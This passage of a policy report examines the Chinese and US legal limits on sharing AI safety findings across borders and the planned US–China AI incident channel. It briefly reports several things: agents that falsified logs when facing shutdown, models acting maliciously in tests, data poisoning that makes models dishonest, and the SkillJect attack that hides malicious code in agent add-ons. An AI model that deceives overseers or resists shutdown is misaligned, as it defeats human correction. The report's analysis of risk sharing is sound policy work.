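The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have produced the most systematic Chinese work on severe risks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, sets two thresholds. If a model crosses the "yellow line", its developer should strengthen safeguards and control its release. If it crosses the higher "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. Models below both lines are in the green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough.

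The laboratory applied these thresholds to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

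Those results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In later work, the laboratory added 17 more complex scenarios to its cyberattack tests. It also found that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated fields. A foreign developer could use this second result to check its own training data, without learning anything confidential about a Chinese product.

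Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks many models over time for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. For each area, it calculates a Risk Index from tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. More capable models with weaker safeguards get a higher index.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reported that, in the platform's first results, the highest index recorded so far had risen 31 percent for cyberattacks and 38 percent for biological risks over a year. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. The August update in AI Safety in China reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key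 threshold.

A severalfold rise in the index is a serious warning, but it doesn't mean the chance of a disaster has risen by the same factor. The index is built from test scores, so it has no natural unit, and changes to the tests in a new version can also affect it. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, and it fits the earlier results, which were already at record levels.

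Other Chinese researchers publish specific failures. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a signatory of the AIIA commitments, tested ten frontier models on tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of them behaved badly more than 65 percent of the time, and that some agents falsified logs when facing shutdown. A separate study describes SkillJect, a method of hiding malicious code in add-ons for programming agents. The method succeeded in 95 percent of attempts across four models, compared with 11 percent for a simpler attack.

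Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank also ranked loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered that risk unlikely in the near term. This ranking may help explain why reporting rules still focus on network damage and content.

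There is therefore a fair amount to share, and foreigners can already read much of it. But this work doesn't cover what a developer learns before release, including training failures, internal logs and attacks the company has not yet fixed. Outside evaluators generally don't have that material either.

### The 2021 regulation on vulnerabilities

The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products are the rules that deal most directly with unpublished flaws. MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must assess it, repair it, and report it within two days to a platform that MIIT runs. The report includes the product's name and version, the technical features of the flaw and the damage it could do.

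Article 9 prohibits sharing information about undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals, except the provider of the affected product. If Alibaba found a security flaw in OpenAI's software, it could tell OpenAI, but it could not privately warn Anthropic that Anthropic's software might have the same flaw. If the flaw was in Alibaba's own software, it could not privately tell either American company. The article therefore appears to forbid the kind of exchange that takes place within the Frontier Model Forum.

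Article 9 governs people and organisations that look for vulnerabilities and publish them, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to a private message about its own product. However, few company lawyers would want to make that argument to three government agencies.

The regulation also creates some duties to warn others, which can extend abroad. If the flaw is in a supplier's component, the company must notify that supplier immediately. Once users need to install a repair, the company must also tell those who may be affected, including other manufacturers that build on its product. An American company using a Chinese open-weight model could receive such a warning, though probably only when a repair was ready.

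In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging program used on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not informed the ministry promptly. The regulation allowed Alibaba to contact the foundation, but the suspension gave Chinese companies a strong reason to tell MIIT before they tell anyone abroad, or at least at the same time.

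It is uncertain whether the regulation covers jailbreaks. A downloadable model is software, so officials could reasonably treat a jailbreak as a product vulnerability. But the regulation is designed for flaws that exist in a particular version of a product and can be removed by a repair. A jailbreak may exploit a model's general tendency to follow instructions, work on several companies' models and return in a slightly different form after retraining. CAICT's work on a database of AI vulnerabilities suggests that MIIT's experts are moving toward the broader interpretation, which would include jailbreaks.

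A behavioural failure, such as a model lying to its evaluators, fits the regulation less well, because nobody has broken in and there may be no identifiable defect to repair. A capability result fits worst, since the model is working as designed. However, a test of a model's hacking ability may uncover real vulnerabilities in other companies' products. The regulation would then restrict what the tester could say about each flaw, even if it could report the model's overall score.

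### Data and state secrets

The Data Security Law, also in force since September 2021, covers any recorded information, including test results and conversation logs. Most data can be sent abroad, but "important data" must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) summarises the regulator's definition of important data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

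An ordinary jailbreak would probably not meet this definition of important data, but a working pathogen recipe or a transcript in which a model explains how to attack the power grid might. Rules issued in March 2024 give companies some certainty by requiring them to submit data for assessment as important data only if an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. A developer would probably not rely on this exemption for an obviously dangerous result.

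If a finding depends on what real users typed, the company may also have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law before sending the conversation logs abroad. It can avoid much of this problem by rewriting the prompts or reproducing the failure with invented ones, which is good practice anyway because the recipient rarely needs to know who the user was.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It would cover answering a request from the FBI, but not sending a result to another developer, and most likely not sending one to a technical body such as Britain's AI safety institute. A Chinese company will want to know in advance whether a foreign institute can pass what it receives to the police.

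The restrictions in the Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, depend instead on whether information is classified. The law covers subjects including defence, science and technology, and activities that protect national security. An alarming result from a company's own test of a commercial chatbot is not automatically a state secret. It could become one if the work was for the military or a government agency, or if an authority with the power to classify it did so after receiving a report.

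A company that reports a severe capability to the government may lose the freedom to discuss it with others, which gives it a reason not to report. For state bodies such as CAICT, the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law also protects "work secrets", which are unclassified information from official work whose release could do harm. CAICT may therefore be less able to share a finding with a foreign partner than the company that made the finding.

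The political climate also encourages caution. In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed leaks through foreign AI products among six major risks of AI. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) reports that he also called for a platform to supervise AI safety and for regular guidance on preventing risks. His complaint was about users carelessly sending sensitive information abroad. A planned exchange between safety teams is different, but an employee deciding whether to send an email might not feel sure of the difference.

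### The technology export catalogue

Since October 2026, developers have also had to consider technology trade rules. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as proposals on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of the announcement.

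Two entries in the draft are related to incident findings. One would require a licence to export AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities if it meets specified benchmarks. The other would prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and evade detection if it exceeds certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes both entries, along with a separate prohibition on certain techniques for modifying pathogens.

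These entries could apply to a safety team that does not intend to export a product. The team can report that a model found 40 flaws in a test without sharing the software that directed the model, but the recipient often needs that software to reproduce the result, and it may be controlled technology. Transcripts raise the same problem because a record of a model producing advanced malicious code may contain the code.

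The draft also covers the core technology, including weights and source code, of models that meet any one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on various measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimated that no Chinese model had yet met the first threshold, but that four had met the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The third is so broad that it could cover many others.

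Technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt from the controls. The Ministry of Commerce also promised almost immediate automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. Letting foreigners use a model over the internet would not count as exporting it, so an American evaluator could still reproduce a failure through a Chinese company's normal online service.

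Whether a private warning needs registration is less clear. The published rules require registration when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or transfers control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases later. A free exchange of test results isn't clearly any of these. But ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, and that companies must judge for themselves whether to register.

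### What a company could send

A Chinese developer can publish general evaluation results, descriptions of how models misbehave and vulnerabilities it has already repaired, as long as they contain no classified or otherwise controlled material. Chinese researchers do this regularly, and even publish working attacks such as SkillJect. Publishing findings may also make them easier to discuss with foreigners later, because the export draft exempts public technology and the vulnerability regulation restricts only undisclosed flaws.

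For unpublished material, the answer depends on what the message contains.

| Material | Main restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed security flaw | No transfer to foreign parties other than the product's provider | No approval procedure for private sharing; MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security assess early publication |
| Important data | Security assessment before it leaves China | Cyberspace Administration |
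| Data for a foreign court or police force | Approval in advance | The competent Chinese authority |
| Classified results | No unauthorised disclosure | The body that classified them and the secrecy authorities |
| Listed AI technology | Registration now, and a licence or a ban if the draft becomes final | Commerce authorities |

These rules make it easier to publish findings than to share them confidentially, even though the most dangerous findings should only be shared confidentially. A company can publish a harmless observation without asking anyone, but a working jailbreak for biological weapons is too dangerous to publish and legally risky to send privately. No single office can approve sending it under all the rules, and approval from MIIT might not satisfy the Cyberspace Administration or the commerce ministry.

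The least risky private message would be a short warning that leaves out the prompts, the model's answers and any user data. Z.ai, for example, could tell an American developer that a certain type of request had defeated its biological safeguards, and suggest testing for the same weakness. This would probably avoid the data and export rules, but Z.ai would still need to know whether MIIT considers a jailbreak a vulnerability. If it does, even a brief description could count as information about an undisclosed flaw, which Z.ai is not allowed to send abroad.

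## What American law lets developers share with Chinese companies

American law does not forbid a developer from discussing AI safety with a Chinese company. What the developer may send depends on whether the content counts as "technology" under the export rules, whether it is public, and who receives it. The developer can send a published paper to anyone, but generally needs a licence to send private technical details to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. That list includes seven of the seventeen companies that first signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments.

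### When a finding counts as technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of most civilian goods, software and technology from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Emailing software or technology to someone in Beijing can count as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, excludes information that doesn't meet their definition of technology. That definition covers information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item, and software is an item. If OpenAI tells Zhipu that Zhipu's model gives dangerous answers to questions presented as fiction, it is only describing how a product behaves, which is arguably not technology. If OpenAI also explains how to retrain the model, it is sending information for repairing software, so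 a more useful warning is more likely to count as technology.

The regulations do not cover published information, which means information that the public can get and freely pass on, for example from an open conference or a public website. Under the same exclusion, an author who intends to make a manuscript public may send a draft to foreign co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, or researchers doing fundamental research. An American laboratory that plans to publish a finding could therefore show it to a Chinese academic co-author some weeks before publication. It is less clear that a company's safety team would qualify as a recipient.

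Fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, is exempt on similar terms. But if a company decides to keep its results proprietary, any technology in them becomes subject to the regulations. This is a problem for a confidential exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's, because a jailbreak that is exempt from American export control on a public website may be subject to it in a private message. The Chinese rules on undisclosed vulnerabilities have a similar effect.

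Even when the regulations apply, the developer may not need a licence. BIS puts sensitive items on its Commerce Control List and classes everything else under the regulations as EAR99, which companies can usually send to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. Most safety findings would probably be EAR99, if they count as technology at all. A developer that is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

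### From a published paper to a capability evaluation

Developers need no licence to share a published paper with any Chinese reader, including Huawei. Its authors can also answer questions about it, provided they don't add unpublished technical detail.

American developers can lawfully send a private note about a flaw to most Chinese companies. If the recipient is on the Entity List, the note should probably describe only the symptom, not the cause or the repair. The recipient would then know what to test for but would have to find the cause and the repair itself.

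A set of working jailbreaks is harder to classify. The prompts are only text, and typing one into a chatbot doesn't obviously amount to developing anything. But developers also use them to test safeguards and generate training data, so a cautious lawyer would treat them as technology. If the jailbreaks are EAR99, an American firm could send them to MiniMax without a licence but would need one to send them to Zhipu.

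Developers often publish the scores from a capability evaluation and a general description of the tests. The software that directed the model, the transcripts and the methods for drawing out the capability are more likely to count as technology under the export regulations. The Commerce Control List includes certain tools for generating and delivering intrusion software, so an evaluation that comes with attack tools may need a licence even if the Chinese company receiving it is not on any restricted-party list. The regulations also restrict what Americans anywhere may do in connection with chemical or biological weapons. A statement that a model can help with a pathogen is unlikely to fall under that restriction, but a transcript containing the method might.

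An American firm that lent a Chinese team computing time to reproduce a result might also have to consider the rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What the two American lists forbid

Companies on the Entity List can't receive American goods or technology without a licence, which the government generally refuses, according to BusinessWorld. For companies such as Huawei, the licence requirement extends to EAR99 technology. Listings also tend to last. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a committee from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

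The Entity List restricts what can be sent to listed companies such as Zhipu, so an American developer may read a warning from Zhipu and act on it. The developer may also meet Zhipu's staff and discuss published work. But it could need a licence to reply with technical detail, which makes it difficult for the two companies to work on a problem together.

The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that created it, restricts Pentagon purchasing but does not ban exports. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes it as originally a "name and shame" tool. Congress added the purchasing restrictions later. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy goods or services that include their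 products, with an exception for components. A separate rule bars it from contracting with companies that use the same lobbyists as a listed company.

An American developer can therefore send EAR99 information to a company that is on the Pentagon's list but no other. Its lawyers will still want to check who will use the information. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that dealing with a listed company also carries risks under the export rules on military end users.

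### Checking the seventeen signatories

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Where the Pentagon lists a parent company, the table counts the signatory as listed.

| Signatory | Entity List | Pentagon's 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | By January 2025 |
| SenseTime | October 2019 | By January 2025 |
| iFlytek | October 2019 | No |
| Megvii | October 2019 | No |
| 360 | June 2020 | By January 2025 |
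| 4Paradigm | March 2023 | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | January 2025 | No |
| China Mobile | No | By January 2025 |
| China Telecom's AI subsidiary | No | By January 2025 (parent) |
| Tencent | No | By January 2025 |
| Alibaba | No, except a Singapore unit | June 2026 |
| Baidu | No | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Ant Group, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Volcano Engine | No | No |

Seven of the seventeen signatories are on the Entity List and eight are on the Pentagon's list. Three are on both, and five are on neither. An American firm could deal freely with those five, subject to the ordinary controls on exports to China. If it accepted the risks of dealing with companies on the Pentagon's list, it could share EAR99 information with the ten signatories that are not on the Entity List.

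A firm would have to check the exact company names against the current lists before sending anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed Zhipu, effective 16 January 2025, under the same legal entity that signed the commitments. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) names Qihoo 360 Technology Company, but the signatory is 360 Security Technology. A lawyer could argue that a separately incorporated affiliate isn't covered.

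That argument may not last. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an Affiliates Rule that would extend the licence requirement to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Washington suspended the rule after a trade agreement with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The law firm Dechert notes in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

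Of the five companies, DeepSeek has the least secure legal status. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Whether an American developer may send DeepSeek a set of jailbreaks without a licence therefore depends on relations between the two governments.

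### The reasons for the listings, and the denials

The government gives reasons for both kinds of listing. BusinessWorld reports that Washington listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a sentence or two on each company and says 360 is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, which would worry anyone thinking of sending it an unpublished attack method.

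The Pentagon cites affiliation with MIIT for five of the eight signatories on its list (360, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and SenseTime). The notice doesn't explain what the affiliation consists of. A Chinese company that worked more closely on safety with MIIT's think tank, CAICT, could give the Pentagon more evidence of an affiliation it already counts against companies.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law". The company says it is only following Chinese regulations, as American firms in China must, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). The Pentagon's evidence includes the content-filtering tools that Alibaba develops and sells to other businesses, which show cooperation with state censorship more clearly than military work. Baidu also rejects its listing,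 according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

On 26 October a federal judge blocked the lobbying restriction as it applied to Alibaba, but the company remains on the Pentagon's list (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Courts generally defer to the Pentagon on these listings, and WilmerHale noted in June that the Pentagon had so far defended them successfully. A month after the injunction, the Commerce Department put a Singapore unit of Alibaba on the Entity List, citing a risk that it would divert advanced chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denied ever having done so.

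### How Commerce solved the problem for standards bodies

BIS has already dealt with a similar problem. Engineers from rival companies meet in standards organisations to agree on how networks and devices should work together, and Huawei participates actively. After BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, an American engineer who explained a technical proposal in such a meeting risked exporting technology to a listed company. Companies could have avoided the risk by staying silent, but that would have left more of the decisions to Huawei.

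BIS issued a temporary licence for some standards work in May 2019. In June 2020 it allowed American companies to release EAR99 technology, and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, to Huawei and 114 affiliates for developing a standard. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020) describes this first exception. BIS extended the exception in 2022, but companies commented that the rules still hindered them.

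In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further and stopped applying its export regulations to certain technology and software released for a "standards-related activity". Hogan Lovells (2024) explains that this covers releases to any company on the Entity List. The standard must be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. To justify the change, BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) says that export controls should not impede American participation and leadership in standards work.

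This exception could cover some safety work. American and Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Huawei, could use it to write a common format for reporting jailbreaks, a scale for rating them or a method for testing models. They could probably also discuss particular failures when they needed examples to design the standard.

The exception for standards work would be much harder to use for a confidential warning. If Anthropic told Zhipu about a weakness it had just found, neither company would be developing a standard or planning to publish the method. A firm that brought a stream of secret findings to a standards meeting would be using the exception as a pretext.

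BIS could write a similar exception for safety findings. The case for it would also rest on American interests, since a dangerous flaw in a Chinese open-weight model can harm Americans. However, the standards exception is easy to defend because the resulting standards are eventually published. A safety exception would need other safeguards, such as a narrow list of permitted content and a requirement to send the US government a copy of each message. Chinese companies might be reluctant to join on those terms.

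### Antitrust law and rival developers

Antitrust law, like export law, can limit what developers share, because the companies are competitors. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally judge exchanges of information by their likely effect on competition. A rival can learn almost nothing about prices or plans from a jailbreak, but it may learn from an evaluation of an unreleased model how good a product will be and roughly when to expect it.

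Making decisions jointly is legally riskier than sharing information. If several developers responded to a finding by agreeing to delay their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if they were sincerely worried about safety. It would be safer for each company to decide alone how to respond to a warning.

Companies have some antitrust protection when they share cybersecurity information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted private entities from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The act's original term ended in September 2025 and Congress then passed short extensions, so a firm would need to confirm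 that it is in force. A method of breaking through a model's safeguards might qualify as a threat indicator, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen almost certainly would not.

The 2015 law doesn't limit private entities to American ones, but it excludes foreign powers, including organisations that a foreign government directs and controls. MiniMax might therefore qualify, but China Mobile probably would not, since the Pentagon says in its notice that the Chinese state directly owns and controls it. The exemption removes only the antitrust risk, so a company would still need any export licence that the EAR require.

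No comparable law protects the exchange of AI safety findings in general. The Frontier Model Forum's antitrust arrangements cover only its six members, and the guidance its director requested from Congress would help those members first. Foreign companies would benefit only if Congress wrote the guidance to cover them, and Congress has little political reason to include Chinese companies.

### The cost of being seen to help a rival

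Contact with a Chinese company can be lawful and still cost an American firm business. When the Pentagon's lobbying restriction took effect in June 2026, lobbyists could still legally work for Alibaba, but they risked losing clients that had Pentagon contracts. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew, according to a company filing cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*. Two senior members of Congress had urged the Pentagon to enforce the rule strictly. AI developers that sell to the Pentagon would notice how quickly the lobbyists withdrew.

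DeepSeek presents a similar risk. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the department cited "multiple threat vectors" and the possible transfer of sensitive data to China. The order binds only agencies, so a private developer may still contact DeepSeek. But a developer that helped DeepSeek fix a flaw could expect a congressman to ask why it was improving a product that the government had just banned from its own systems.

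Another objection is commercial, since a safer Chinese model is a stronger competitor. American developers accuse some Chinese companies of copying their models, and the developers' shareholders may not see why those companies should get free security advice. But many Americans use Chinese open-weight models, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A developer could defend a warning on those grounds, especially if it had told the US government first. A regular private exchange that outsiders couldn't inspect would be harder to defend.

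### Lawful now, with a licence, or only with new rules

| What an American developer sends | To a company not on the Entity List | To a company on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper or public test set | Lawful | Lawful |
| Short warning without technical detail | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Working jailbreaks or repair advice | Usually lawful | Probably needs a licence |
| Detailed evaluation with tools and transcripts | Depends on the contents, and attack tools may need a licence | Needs a licence |
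| Technical contribution to a published standard | Lawful | Generally lawful under the 2024 rule |

A licence might work for a single planned project, such as a joint test with Zhipu. It is poorly suited to incidents, because the developer would have to apply after discovering the problem, wait for several departments to review the application, and expect a refusal.

If a standing exchange of confidential technical findings included the seven companies on the Entity List, it would need a new exception or a broad advance licence. BIS could create either without Congress, as it did for standards. Congress would have to pass any antitrust exemption for sharing findings about dangerous capabilities, but a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the antitrust risk sooner. Until then, an American developer with an urgent warning for Zhipu can lawfully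 describe the symptom, but probably can't send the prompts that would let Zhipu reproduce it.

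## The US–China government incident channel and the network of safety institutes

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It was not yet working in mid-November, and the two governments had not announced who would run it, what would trigger a notice or what a notice would contain. Government-backed AI safety institutes might also share findings with each other, but China does not belong to their international network.

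### From Beijing to Washington

The channel grew out of a broader plan for talks. During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. They planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. His remarks, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), concerned development and governance in general and didn't mention incidents.

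Bessent made the proposal on Sunday 20 September, when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan before President Xi's state visit. Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) describes a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). This probably made the proposal easier for Beijing to accept, since neither side had to concede anything in the dispute over chips.

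The leaders endorsed the idea within the week. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China issued its own eight-point statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are nearly identical. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026". Each text has one sentence on the incident channel, which endorses it in principle and leaves its design for later.

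According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". In September, the two governments published separate texts that used different terms for the technology. The difference in terms matters little in itself, but the governments will need a common definition of an incident before they can agree on when to report one.

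The Chinese statement, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A military AI failure could therefore fall under two arrangements, and neither government has explained how responsibility would be divided between them.

### The November talks

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in the remarks the Treasury released, he gave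 no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out.

Sources told Reuters shortly afterwards that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed it in September, but the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relays the report. Such contact can work well in a crisis if the right person answers, but it depends on a few people who have many other duties and little technical knowledge of AI.

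Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried by Global Times (2026). Trump told the APEC gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can reject global rules and still want a warning from a rival. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

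The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations", but did not say what they would be (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

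It is unclear whether the dialogue round due by November took place. The leaders did discuss AI, and American officials may count that conversation as the round. There is no clear public record of a separate session, with named delegations and an agenda, at which officials worked on the channel. As of early December, there is also no public announcement that the channel has opened. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where officials could announce its opening.

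### What would trigger a notice

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Before the November talks, specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave several answers that would produce very different channels.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger for a notice is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This test would be fairly easy to apply, because an investigator can usually establish that a break-in occurred. It would also produce a notice before anyone knew how much damage the agent had done.

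Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. That threshold would keep the number of notices low, so officials would be more likely to take each one seriously. But the warning would arrive after the harm, and an agent that entered a hospital's network and left without breaking anything might not qualify, even if the next intrusion would shut the hospital down.

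Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her research category is the broadest of the proposals, since it could include a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment. Governments may resist that breadth because a company's unexpected results reveal what its unreleased models can do, and each government regards those capabilities as a national advantage.

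Bessent has named subjects for the talks that go beyond accidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that they include uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. If the spread of weapons capabilities became a trigger for notices, a laboratory test could justify one before anyone had misused the model. A Chinese developer might find that its open-weight model could give terrorists real help with a pathogen. The Americans would want to know this at once, because anyone in the United States could already have downloaded the model.

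### What a notice would contain, and who would send it

Reuters's sources said the channel is meant to keep incidents or misunderstandings from becoming national security crises. To do that, a notice needs to cover what happened, whether the system is still running and whether the government ordered the action. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American power company, Beijing's most urgent message would be that the break-in was an accident, not an attack.

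A developer checking its own models would want different information, namely what the agent was trying to do, how it got out and which safeguard failed. Diplomats could prevent a military response without exchanging any of this, but engineers in the other country would then be no better prepared for the next case. The channel could also carry technical details, but neither government has said that it will, and neither September text mentions companies.

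The recipient would also have to believe the notice. A government that had carried out a cyberattack could falsely blame a runaway agent, so a claim of an accident might not reassure the recipient without evidence. Evidence such as the agent's logs would make the claim more credible but would also expose how the developer's system works. Triolo remarks that the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and this probably applies most strongly to such evidence.

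Triolo says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. China's current reporting rules cover serious damage to networks, but it is unclear whether they cover a dangerous test result. American developers' arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are voluntary.

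OpenAI's delay of about three months in telling Australian officials about the health data portal shows the problem. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had waited as long to tell Washington, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report. Chinese officials might have discovered the intrusion themselves and drawn their own conclusions about who was behind it.

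So far Bessent and He Lifeng, who mainly handle trade, have done the political work. Neither the Treasury nor a vice premier's office is an obvious place to judge whether an agent's behaviour was dangerous. Triolo suggests that the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The natural American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules, so Chinese officials may wonder who else in the department would read their notices.

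### A possible role for CAICT and CnAISDA

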